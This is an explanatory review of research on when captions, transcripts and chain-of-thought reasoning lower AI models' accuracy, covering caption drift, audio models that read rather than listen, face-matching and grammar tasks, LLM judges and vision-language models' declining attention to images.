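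In *The Telephone Game*, Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had seven systems alternate between drawing and captioning, with each step based on the previous output. One chain started from a request for a suitcase to the left of a banana. By the fifth step, the system had drawn two bananas and an unconvincing suitcase. The suitcase then disappeared, and a later caption described 14 bananas. In another chain, a red pickup truck became a large articulated lorry. Every step looked reasonable, so a test of one caption or one drawing would have missed the problem.

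The system BAGEL preserved the meaning over many rounds, while Vila-U and Janus lost it quickly. Mollah and colleagues compared the systems by fitting a curve to the similarity between the original and each later version: *y* = *αg*^(−*β*) + *γ*, where *g* is the number of steps and *β* sets how fast the similarity falls towards its final level, *γ*. Similarity typically fell sharply in the first few steps and more slowly afterwards.

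The losses follow a pattern. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a study in which Arend Hintze and two colleagues ran an image generator and a captioning model in a loop. Whatever the first prompt was, the pictures soon settled on familiar themes such as city skylines, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the same thing happened with four generators and four captioning models. Hintze mostly blames the training images, which show what people like to photograph. When a caption leaves something open, the generator fills it in with something common, and the next caption includes that detail as if it had been in the original picture.

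Mollah and colleagues found drift even in chains that began with an image. In one example, people appeared around a parked truck, and the group grew to at least nine. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) argues that chains starting from an image should still drift less than those starting from text, because an image leaves less open to interpretation.

These experiments exaggerate the loss in an ordinary pipeline, which writes one caption and never draws a new image. Some of the drift also occurs because image generators ignore part of the caption. But similar drift could occur whenever AI models pass descriptions to one another and nobody goes back to the original.

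### Answering questions about a voice from its transcript

A transcript is a caption for speech. It records the words but not the pitch, accent or tremble in the speaker's voice. A voice assistant that transcribes a caller's speech and sends only the text to a language model can't detect whether the caller is crying. Newer audio models take the recording itself as input, but many still answer as if they had only a transcript.

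*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) tested this with 2,000 artificial recordings in which the words contradict the voice. In one, a young adult claims to be old, and the model has to pick the speaker's age group from four options. Across 12 models, an average of 15.3% of answers matched the voice, which is worse than guessing, and 64.3% matched the words. For GPT-4o Audio, 8.6% of answers matched the voice and 81.6% matched the words.

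Pang and colleagues then played the recordings backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves pitch, volume and timbre. The share of answers that matched the voice rose to 43.9% for GPT-4o Audio and from 24.7% to 39.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models were therefore receiving at least some of the information about the voice, and the words had been interfering with their use of it.

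The researchers also examined the internal activity of audio models and found that some of the information about the voice faded in the later layers of the audio encoder. Some also reached the language model, which often failed to use it. When they gave one model, Audio Flamingo 3, better access to the earlier layers and trained it to prefer answers that fit the voice, its score rose from 17.4% to 65.2%.

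Recordings in which the words contradict the voice are unusual, so a test built from them will make models look worse than they would in most conversations. But the problem also appears without a contradiction. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that six models tended to label emotions as "neutral" when the words were neutral, and did little better than chance when only the voice conveyed the emotion.

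*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) tested voice systems on callers whose delivery contradicted their words. In one case, described in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026), a crying caller to an emergency line insisted that everything was fine, and OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 ended the call. The systems could mostly recognise distress when asked about it, but they did not act on it without being prompted.

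### Missing information and interference

For both the audio models that improved on reversed speech and the witnesses in the recoding interference experiments, words competed with information that was still available. In a pipeline, the text model never receives that information.

A warning, a maze or music helped some people because their memory of the face had survived. Warning a text model that its caption may be incomplete could make it decline to answer more often, but could not help it pick the right man from five identical descriptions. Removing the caption would not help either, since the model would then have no information about the photographs. In the five-face example, the caption leaves accuracy at chance, whereas words pushed it below chance in the audio test.

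A false caption can push a text model's accuracy below chance. The model receives no image to check the caption against, so it follows the mistake.

The remedy is to go back to the photograph. The system could send the captioning model a follow-up question, such as whether the man has freckles, or give the text model the photograph along with the caption. *BLINK-Twice* (2025) recommends that future models query the image repeatedly, because models that reason mainly in language still depend on what they perceived at the start. If a model still fails with all the photographs in its input, the cause must be something other than missing detail in the caption.

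## Chain-of-thought on tasks where verbal thinking hurts people

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI models lose accuracy from chain-of-thought on the kinds of task where putting thoughts into words hurts people.

### Six tasks from psychology

Liu and colleagues collected such tasks from the psychology literature, sorted them into six kinds and adapted one representative experiment from each. They then compared direct answering with chain-of-thought, usually by changing a line or two of the instructions. In the grammar task, for example, they replaced an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No" with a request to reason first.

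| Task | What the model had to do | Amount of material |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Find the person in one picture among five other pictures | 500 problems |
| Artificial grammars | Read 15 strings of letters, then judge whether a new string follows the same rules | 4,400 problems |
| Exceptions | Learn which of two classes each of ten vehicles belongs to, with feedback after each guess | 240 lists |
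| Logical inconsistency | Judge whether two statements can both be true | 3,216 problems |
| Tilting cups | Choose how full a cup must be for its water to reach the rim at the same angle as another cup's | 100 problems |
| Apartments | Choose the best of four apartments, each with 80 stated features | 300 problems |

The researchers expected chain-of-thought to lower models' accuracy on the first three tasks, where the difficulty seems to come from language itself or from a preference for simple rules. They thought a drop was less likely on the other three, where models differ from people. The people in the logic experiment had no training in logic, whereas models have been trained on a great deal of it. People judge the cups better when they imagine tilting them, which a model probably can't do. And people forget the features of an apartment, while a model still has the list in its context.

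### Where the models lost accuracy

The table lists results for direct answering first and chain-of-thought second. Guessing would give 20% on faces and 50% on grammars. For exceptions, the figures show the average number of rounds a model needed to classify all ten vehicles correctly, with a limit of 15.

| Model | Faces | Grammars | Exceptions (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0%, 51.2% | 87.5%, 64.4% | 2.9, 12.5 |
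| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8%, 94.8% | 65.9%, 67.7% | 2.3, 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0%, 29.6% | 70.7%, 62.7% | 2.4, 5.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0%, 54.6% | 68.0%, 62.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 65.9%, 57.1% | – |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8%, 13.8% | – | – |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2%, 6.0% | – | – |

Three other Llama models lost about 2 percentage points each on grammars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only 3 points on faces, but its errors more than doubled, from 11 to 26 in 500 problems.

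In the exceptions task, one feature of each vehicle, such as whether it drives on glaciers or in jungles, indicated the right class for eight vehicles out of ten. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could look up the answer it had received in an earlier round. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually classified all ten correctly by the second or third round. With chain-of-thought, it did better in the first round, when it had no earlier answers to look up. It then stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions.

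### Where reasoning helped or made little difference

On the logical inconsistency task, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% on one of the three sets of statements, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 56% to 82%. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell by 3 to 8 percentage points on each set, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell by about 5 points on two of them.

No model's score changed significantly on the tilting cups. With only 100 problems, the margin of error is about 13 points, so this test could have missed a loss as large as GPT-4o's on faces.

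Chain-of-thought improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at choosing the best apartment by 10 to 14 points, depending on how close the options were. Liu and colleagues defined the best apartment as the one with the highest average rating across its features, which suits a model that works through a list and adds up the scores. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from above 40% to between 5% and 20%, because it often failed to give any answer after reasoning.

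### The comparison with 378 earlier results

A few drops in accuracy would mean little if chain-of-thought often lowered accuracy anyway, so Liu and colleagues checked their results against 378 comparisons from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2025), which covers 14 models on common benchmarks. According to Liu and colleagues, that study found that chain-of-thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, and can lower accuracy on tasks such as classifying text.

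Liu and colleagues compared their own 50 results with 100,000 random samples of 50 drawn from the earlier results. None of the samples had as large an average loss as their 50, and only 11 had at least as many losses.

Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy in 30 of the 50 results. It did so in 17 of the 18 results for faces, grammars and exceptions, but in only 13 of the 32 for the other tasks. The psychology literature therefore seems a good place to look for tasks on which chain-of-thought lowers accuracy.

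The comparison overstates the certainty because it treats the 50 results as independent, though they come from only six tasks. If some feature of a task makes chain-of-thought less accurate, several models will lose accuracy on it. The 50 results also include three large drops for Llama 3.1 70B on the apartments task, which came largely from missing answers. Even a perfect comparison could not show that people and models lose accuracy for the same reason.

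### Is the loss on faces verbal overshadowing?

Unlike participants in the 1990 experiments, the model did not have to remember the face. All the pictures stayed in its input, so chain-of-thought did not damage a memory of the face. Liu and colleagues had tried adding an unrelated task before the choice, but some tasks made the answers erratic, and others had little effect because the model still had access to the first picture.

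The models were also told only to think step by step, not to describe anyone in detail. In the published example of a failure, GPT-4o wrote a few sentences about hairstyle, ear shape and clothing before choosing the wrong picture, whereas witnesses in the 1990 study wrote for five minutes.

Liu and colleagues gave all five candidates the same seven attributes, as in the caption example. If the loss came from relying on words that fit every candidate, it should shrink when the candidates' descriptions differ. When they tested GPT-4o on 100 sets with differing descriptions, chain-of-thought lowered its accuracy from 61% to 32%. That 29-point loss is more than twice the original 13 points, although the difference between the two losses has a margin of error of about 15 points.

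They treat this result as evidence that the effect generalises. But verbal overshadowing can't easily explain it, because here a few words about hair or age should have been enough to rule out most of the wrong faces. This suggests that chain-of-thought hurt performance in some other way, perhaps by leading the model to confuse the pictures or give no usable answer.

The two InternVL2 models scored below the 20% expected from guessing even when they answered directly. Liu and colleagues explain that weaker models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person. Because the form of the answer can affect scores this much, a further fall with chain-of-thought is weak evidence about how well these models can distinguish faces.

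To rule out confusion about picture order, Liu and colleagues also showed GPT-4o 100 pairs of pictures, half of which showed the same person, and asked whether each pair matched. Accuracy fell from 72% with direct answering to 62% with chain-of-thought. This makes confusion about order a less likely explanation, but the 10-point drop has a margin of error of about 13 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent.

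The drop could also come entirely from a change in criterion, with the model requiring stronger evidence before it answers "same". Suppose that with direct answering it answers "same" for 72% of the matching pairs and 28% of the others, and with chain-of-thought for 28% of the matching pairs and 4% of the others. These invented figures give exactly the two accuracies in the experiment, but d′ is 1.17 in both cases.

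### Grammars and exceptions under the same scrutiny

Liu and colleagues' largest grammar result is a drop of 36 points, from 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly to 57.7% for o1-preview. They compared two different models because OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason before answering and gave users no way to turn this off. The gap could therefore reflect any difference between the models. But GPT-4o also fell from 94% to 63% on a set of 440 problems when it used chain-of-thought, so most of the gap does not depend on switching models.

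GPT-4o's loss was unusually large, however. The other seven models with a direct comparison lost about 4 points on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nothing. If every model found grammars hard to put into words, we would expect their losses to be more similar.

In one case, a false rule that GPT-4o had stated led it to a wrong answer. It wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, then rejected a valid string because it had six. In fact, nine of the fifteen examples had fewer than seven letters. This resembles a witness who writes "long nose" and then looks for one, but it is also a simple counting error. String length is easy to put into words, so the failure doesn't show that the grammar can't be described.

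A hint to look at pairs of neighbouring letters raised GPT-4o's chain-of-thought score only from 64% to 68%, compared with 87.5% when it answered directly. Asking it to generate several lines of reasoning and vote for the best one gave a similarly small improvement.

The loss on exceptions was much easier to remove. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate and first check whether it had already seen that plate. It then classified every vehicle correctly by the second round in all 15 trials, with or without chain-of-thought. So the model could state the right method and follow it, but did not use it by default.

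In another version, Liu and colleagues replaced the plate with a label of 0 or 1 that always matched the class. Although this rule is very easy to state, chain-of-thought did not succeed within seven rounds in 29 of 30 trials, while direct answering needed 1.84 rounds on average. The model seems to have settled on a plausible rule about climate and kept to it despite the feedback. People make a similar mistake when they have to explain categories with exceptions.

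The two conditions in the exceptions test also differed in more than whether the model reasoned. Only the chain-of-thought instructions invited the model to guess if it was unsure, because it sometimes refused to answer. The models also reasoned before each guess, whereas people in the original experiment gave explanations after learning the right answer.

### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

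The models in these tests date from 2024. Studies of reasoning models from 2025 and 2026, which write long chains of thought before they answer, use related tasks instead of the original six. Some of these models still do worse when they reason more, but others improve. These studies don't show whether current models would still fail at the original tasks involving faces, grammars and exceptions.

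The closest test of grammars is *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025), in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini judged strings of letters and got feedback after each one. GPT-4o was more accurate, though the statistical evidence was only moderate. When the models judged sentences in an invented language, neither accepted any ungrammatical ones, but GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical ones, while o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence. That could reflect extreme caution rather than a failure to learn the pattern. In a task on learning plural endings, o3-mini identified the regular ending in 17 of 30 runs and GPT-4o in none.

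*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences on games with hidden rules. In its chess variant, a piece might move in a straight line and then one square diagonally, and the models had to infer such rules from a short record of play. Non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 found one of the unusual rules 55% to 65% of the time. Reasoning models, including o3, did so less than 25% of the time. Most models found the normal rules more than 90% of the time.

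The comparison was again between different models, the full DeepSeek-V3 and a much smaller version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Every model also had to state the rule in words, so the experiment compares more reasoning with less and cannot show how verbal judgment differs from unspoken judgment.

Jin and colleagues propose a simple model of how reasoning can increase an error. If *e* is the distance between the current answer and the right one, each step changes it as follows:

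*e*ₖ = (1 − *γα*)*e*ₖ₋₁ − *γε*

Here *γ* is how far a step moves the answer, *α* is how well it addresses the problem, and *ε* is random error. A useful step has a positive *α* and shrinks the existing error, while a misleading step has a negative *α* and enlarges it. Jin and colleagues derive an ideal length of reasoning, beyond which further steps do harm. But if *γ*, *α* and the amount of random error stay constant, the expected squared error can only keep falling, keep rising or stay level. An ideal length in the middle therefore requires later steps to be worse than earlier ones.

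Comparing a model with itself is more informative. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied only how much each model reasoned. They asked the models, for example, whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Most listeners would say yes, although the sentence is logically true even if all the boys play.

With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models gave the strictly logical reading of "some" or "or" more often, and four gave it less often. GPT-5 became 21 points less likely to infer "not all" from "some", while DeepSeek-V4 became more likely to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted in one direction when the question had two answers and in the other when it had three. In Qwen3-8B, a little reasoning strengthened the everyday reading, and the logical reading prevailed only after more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words).

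This shows that writing out reasoning can change a judgment people normally make without a stated rule. The logical reading is defensible, and the same models often became better at understanding indirect answers and figures of speech, so the change isn't simply a loss of accuracy. It also has little to do with things that are hard to describe, because the "not all" reading is easy to put into words.

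*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 trick questions. Extended reasoning improved both models' scores by about 3 points. GPT-5.4 lost 13 points on questions about negation and exceptions, but that category has five questions, and the drop amounts to two fewer correct answers out of fifteen, which is too little evidence of a lasting weakness with exceptions.

The loss was larger on questions about what other people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 scored 83.8% on one benchmark at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Effort made almost no difference on two other benchmarks.

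Part of that loss may come from unfinished answers. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens where they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on the same benchmark clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where that limit would fall. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made the model answer, it scored 70.6%, compared with 48.1% when they let it continue and 55.8% without reasoning. Stopping early may have prevented overthinking, or it may just have ensured an answer.

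### Finding a pattern in examples

The most direct follow-up on learning from examples is *The Curse of CoT*, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025). They gave 16 models a few example inputs and outputs and asked for the output for a new input. The nine sets of problems included puzzles with coloured grids, lists of numbers and translation into invented languages. Direct answering beat chain-of-thought by 5.1 percentage points on average, a relative improvement of about 20%.

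Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose rules for these examples that can be stated in words, so the loss can't come from a rule being impossible to state. It could still come from a model failing to find the right words. On one set, the models stated the right rule and applied it correctly only 5% of the time, yet chain-of-thought gave the right answer 17% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can use a pattern it has failed to state, and that a wrong statement then interferes.

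They also ran a control that most chain-of-thought studies lack, in which the models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number before answering. This put text between the examples and the answer without any reasoning about the problem. It generally lowered accuracy, and more text usually lowered it further. Moving the model's own reasoning ahead of the examples recovered much of the loss, but not all.

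Some of the harm therefore comes from the distance between the examples and the answer. But on two sets of problems, irrelevant text did less harm than real reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer. So the content of the reasoning also mattered, as recoding interference would predict for a misleading description.

Reasoning models did not clearly do better than models that answered directly. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% on three of the sets, about the same as the 26.5% DeepSeek-V3 scored when answering directly, using about a thirteenth as many tokens. R1 did better on visual puzzles but worse on one of the invented languages. Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and o1-mini, scored well below the models that answered directly.

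### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Deciding that one essay is slightly better than another depends partly on overall impression, so explaining the decision might make it worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared grading with and without chain-of-thought, averaging the possible scores weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model gives 60% to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the average is 4.4. Judging without chain-of-thought was more accurate in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used these averages.

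Overshadowing is only one possible reason. If the written reasoning ends with "this deserves a 4", the model may put almost all the probability on 4, and the probability-weighted average no longer shows that the essay nearly earned a 5. The model's assessment of the essay could be as good as before, and only the score less precise.

Reasoning can also affect an LLM judge that only reads it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) gave judges answers either alone or with the reasoning that had led to them. We can calculate discriminability and criterion for one judge, Qwen3-8B, from its published rates.

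| | Answer alone | Answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge accepted | 76% | 99% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepted | 57% | 91% |
| Judgments that were right overall | 55% | 41% |
| d′ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| c | −0.4 | −1.8 |

Overall accuracy fell by 13 points because the judge accepted almost everything and most of the answers were wrong, but d′ did not fall. The d′ value of 1.0 is imprecise because it depends on the few correct answers that the judge rejected. Even so, accuracy alone would have suggested that the judge had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

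### How to test for a shared cause

The face task could provide much better evidence with a few changes. Researchers can test a model on the same 500 problems under many conditions, and no memory of earlier attempts carries over, as it would with a human witness. They could insert different texts before the answer and see which ones reduce accuracy.

| Text before the answer | If the description competes with the image | If describing makes the model focus on parts | If any extra text does harm |
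|---|---|---|---|
| Correct details that fit all five faces | loss | loss | loss |
| A wrong detail that fits one of the wrong faces | more choices of that face | loss, with no pull towards that face | loss, with no pull towards that face |
| A description of an unrelated face | little loss | loss | loss |
| A sonnet | little loss | little loss | loss |

Adding a false detail to a description is the most useful test of whether the description's content does harm. When GPT-4o answered directly, it was wrong 36% of the time, or about 9% for each of the four wrong faces if it always chose a face. If a false "scar on the chin" raised the rate of choosing the one man with a scar from 9% to 15%, a test with 500 problems would have about an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Adding a correct detail that only the right man has should improve accuracy. If it lowers accuracy as much as a false detail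 does, the content of the description is not the cause.

In several experiments, describing one face made people worse at recognising another. If describing one face also makes a model worse at recognising others, but a sonnet of the same length does not, it becomes more plausible that the description changes how the model uses the images. Unrelated words also interfered in the small network built by Hatano and colleagues, though, so researchers should also test the model on separate features. A model that has shifted to using individual features should become better at matching noses and worse at matching whole faces.

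Half of the problems should leave out the right person and allow the answer "none of these". Researchers could then use the model's probabilities for each answer to plot ROC curves for direct answering and chain-of-thought. Comparing the curves would help separate a change in how well the model recognizes the person (discriminability) from a change in how readily it chooses someone (criterion). A version without "none of these" would provide a further check, as it did in eyewitness studies. In both versions, researchers should count missing and unusable answers separately from wrong choices.

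These tests assume that a model perceives something it does not put into words, which isn't always true. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models matched shapes about as well from their own written descriptions as from the images, which leaves little for words to overshadow. GPT-4o scored 64% when answering directly on faces with matching descriptions, which suggests that it uses more than the seven attributes those faces share. But its own description of each face might include that extra information, so researchers should also test it with only those descriptions.

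A fair comparison would also give people the models' task. They would match faces with all the photographs in view, and half of them would describe the first face before choosing. If describing it didn't make them less accurate, a model's drop in accuracy from chain-of-thought on that task would need a different explanation from the one for witnesses.

Researchers could also make the models' task more like the witnesses' by using faces that a model learned in training and can no longer see. *Modal Aphasia* (2025), a possible starting point, trained models on invented people. The models could draw an accurate portrait from a name, but when asked about that person's eye colour or hairstyle in words, they usually did little better than guessing. Researchers could ask such a model to describe the person before drawing the portrait, to test whether a poor description impairs the use of a good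 visual memory.

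## How written reasoning can draw a model away from the image

In the face-matching test, GPT-4o did worse with chain-of-thought even though all the photographs stayed in its input. One possible cause is that as a model's own text gets longer, it comes to influence the answer more than the image does.

### From image to words

Most vision-language models have three parts, as Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) explain in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an image token. An adapter converts the image tokens into the format that the language model uses for words, and may merge some of them (the Qwen models merge every four into one). The language model then receives the image tokens and the question, and writes its response one text token at a time.

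To produce each new token, the language model gives every earlier token a score and combines information from all of them, with more weight on those that score higher. These weights, known as *attention*, add up to 1, so the image, the question and the model's own text compete for a fixed total. If *V* is the sum of exp(score) over the image tokens and *T* is the same sum over the text tokens, then

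image's share of attention = *V* / (*V* + *T*)

*Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) points out that the number of image tokens is fixed, while the text grows with every token the model writes. Suppose there are 1,000 image tokens and 100 question tokens, all with the same attention score. The image gets 91% of the attention at the start, 50% after the model has written 900 tokens, and 20% after 3,900. For the image to keep its 91% share after 900 tokens, each image token would need ten times the weight of a text token.

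Real models don't weight all tokens equally, and a small share of attention to the image may be enough if it falls on the right part. The model also computes each text token's internal vectors partly from the image, so they may carry visual detail that the word doesn't express. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that a model is losing accuracy.

### Taking the image away halfway through

Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found that in eight models, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. Because attention doesn't show what affects the answer, they also deleted all the image tokens partway through the reasoning. This removed up to 59% of the input with only a very small loss of accuracy. In the earlier study by Sammani and colleagues,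 deleting the image early clearly lowered accuracy, but deleting it after about 200 tokens made almost no difference.

These deletions left the internal vectors of the text tokens in place. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed those vectors too in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They tested the reasoning model QVQ-72B on maths questions that it could not answer without the figure. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning and made it continue from its written text alone. It scored 40.9% when stopped halfway, compared with 43.1% when it kept the image throughout. Removing the image much earlier lowered its score by about 20 points.

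Sun and colleagues call this "visual forgetting" and treat it as a fault. But the model may no longer need the image, just as a student who has copied the angles from a diagram no longer needs the diagram. The test doesn't show whether the model had already taken what it needed from the image or was missing details that would have helped. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found that attention to the image fell faster on maths problems than when models compared two pictures, yet written reasoning helps most with maths.

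Neglecting the image does more damage when the text contains a mistake. A model normally can't delete a token it has written, so a wrong count or colour stays in its input and affects everything after it. *GeoReason* (2026) cites an analysis of the reasoning model Vision-R1 in which 55% of wrong answers came from perception errors. In 32% of those cases, or about 18% of all errors, the model would have been right if it had answered at some earlier point. No single stopping point would correct all of them, and accuracy on the two benchmarks in that analysis fell by only a little over 2 points from its peak.

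### Longer reasoning and hallucination

A model *hallucinates* when it describes something that isn't in the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. On five perception benchmarks, every reasoning model hallucinated more than the model it came from. The reasoning models also gave less attention to the image, especially in their deeper layers.

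This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length, because the extra training may have harmed perception whether or not the model writes anything. The researchers therefore made the same model reason for longer or shorter by limiting the number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue, or adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with long answers. Accuracy typically rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer, and the best length was greater for maths than for questions about what a picture shows.

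These models did worse on both kinds of task when the researchers left the reasoning section empty. A model trained to write before answering may depend on doing so, even for tasks its original version could do without writing.

Sammani and colleagues avoided the training problem by testing ordinary models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They also ran a test closer to the 1990 face experiments. The model first described the image in full, then answered with both the image and its description available. The table gives the average change from direct answering, in percentage points, for the seven Qwen models they tested.

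| Benchmark | What it tests | Reasoning step by step | Describing the image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | maths with figures | +11.4 | −0.3 |
| LogicVista | logic with figures | +11.1 | −1.3 |
| MMStar | a mixture of perception and reasoning | +3.4 | −0.8 |
| HallusionBench | illusions and misleading questions | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| RealWorldQA | spatial understanding | −2.5 | −1.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered the RealWorldQA scores of six of the seven models. The losses were small, but a similar pattern appeared on a second perception benchmark and in the parts of MMStar that require little reasoning. The pattern was milder in GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's strongest model.

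Describing the image first did little harm but, on average, didn't help. The large gains on maths and logic therefore come from what the model does after the description, such as adding two angles and using the total in a later step, rather than from the description itself. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at 300 tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 11 points on WeMath but gained about 1 on RealWorldQA.

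Written reasoning therefore tends to improve visual answers when the model can copy the relevant facts, such as labels, lengths and numbers, almost exactly from the image and then has several steps to work through. It tends to hurt when the answer depends on a single visual judgment, because the extra text records nothing useful and gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Repeated revision was even worse. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 70% to 50% on RealWorldQA when it had to keep refining its answer, and recovered 10 points with the 300-token limit.

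### Visual information that models don't use

Models can also underuse an image before they write anything. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared full vision-language models with their own image encoders. A task might show a dot on one picture and four lettered dots on another, and ask which of the four marks the same spot. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its numbers for the marked patches and picked the closest match. The table shows the results for a model built on the encoder DINOv2.

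| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same spot in two views | 82% | 17% | 25% |
| Match the same part of two objects | 54% | 23% | 30% |
| Judge which object is closer | 89% | 65% | 60% |
| Match artistic style | 68% | 53% | 45% |

The full model did little better with the picture than without it, and on the matching tasks it did worse. But the researchers could still read the right answers from the image tokens at nearly every layer of the language model. Adjusting the prompt helped only slightly. Training the language model on the tasks helped more than training the encoder or the adapter.

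The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because the researchers selected the patches for it to compare, while the full model had to find the dots and letters itself. *DepthLM*, presented at a 2026 conference, supports this explanation. It identifies pointing to the right pixel as one of the main obstacles to judging depth. After training with text answers and clear visual markers, a vision-language model matched the accuracy of specialised vision programs. So connecting an encoder to a language model doesn't inevitably cause this neglect.

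None of this measures the effect of written reasoning, but it means that when a model fails to use an image after a long chain of thought, the chain may have little to do with the failure.

### When text and image disagree

Xie and Alanwar measured how much weight models give to an image and a sentence when the two conflict. They showed six vision-language models a ruled line with a blurry marker and a sentence stating an interval that contained the marker's position. They varied the blur and the width of the interval, and on some trials they made the image and sentence disagree slightly.

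When someone combines two independent estimates, the best weight for each depends on how precise it is. If *σ*ᵢ is the typical error of an estimate from the image and *σ*ₜ that of one from the text, then for errors that follow a bell curve

best weight on the image = (1/*σ*ᵢ²) / (1/*σ*ᵢ² + 1/*σ*ₜ²)

If the image is twice as precise, it should get a weight of 0.8. Xie and Alanwar used a version of this rule suited to intervals and estimated each model's precision from its errors when given one source at a time.

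All six models gave the image more weight when they should have, but they adjusted too little. If the best weight on the image rose by 0.5, Qwen3-VL-32B raised its weight by about 0.41 and Phi-4-multimodal by only about 0.06. Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of answers copied the midpoint of the interval in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 on the image may therefore mean the model copied the midpoint most of the time and read the image the rest of the time.

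But text doesn't always override the image. In a second experiment, the researchers recoloured familiar objects, for example by making a banana purple. The models reported the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of that answer by only 4 to 9 percentage points. In most of the models, the name had a relatively stronger effect when the picture's colours were faded.

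Xie and Alanwar also gave robot controllers instructions that conflicted with the scene. When only the instruction had identified the task during training, OpenVLA-OFT followed the conflicting instruction 97% of the time. When the arrangement of objects had always predicted the task, it did so at most 1% of the time. For another controller, π₀.₅, the figures were 97% and 28%. Whether a model neglects text or images seems to depend partly on which it needed during training.

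In these experiments the researchers supplied the conflicting text, and a model might treat its own reasoning differently. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a test closer to that situation, in which a model has to answer a question about a picture after a conversation that describes it falsely. Varying the distance between the false description and the answer would show how long the error keeps affecting the model.

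### Training with and without written reasoning

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, trained the same small models in two ways. They rewarded one version for writing out its reasoning and then answering correctly, and the other for answering correctly without writing out any reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Test | 2B, reasoning | 2B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 7B, direct |
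|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (11 datasets for 2B, 4 for 7B) | 81.3% | 84.4% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| CV-Bench (counting and spatial judgments) | 70.4% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| PuzzleVQA (visual patterns) | 52.5% | 70.9% | 66.6% | 80.7% |
| MathVista | 44.9% | 48.8% | 64.6% | 59.1% |
| MathVision | 16.5% | 13.5% | 21.7% | 18.1% |

Among the classification datasets, the gap between the 2B models was largest for makes and models of car, where the direct version scored 92.5% and the reasoning version 80.2%. Telling similar cars apart is much like telling faces apart, since the differences are easier to see than to describe. But writing doesn't always help even when a task requires reasoning. The puzzles require several steps, and the direct version of the larger model still scored 14 points higher than the reasoning version. Li and colleagues suggest that these steps are visual,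 or that the models were too weak to write useful reasoning about them.

Part of the harm arises during training. The researchers trained a third version to answer first and explain afterwards, so that its explanation could not influence the answer. On CV-Bench, the 2B model trained this way scored 73.7%, about halfway between the scores of the other two versions. Having to write an explanation, even after the answer, seems to have made learning less efficient. When the researchers stopped the reasoning version from writing out its reasoning during the test, its scores on spatial questions and puzzles improved, so the text also did some harm while the model was answering.

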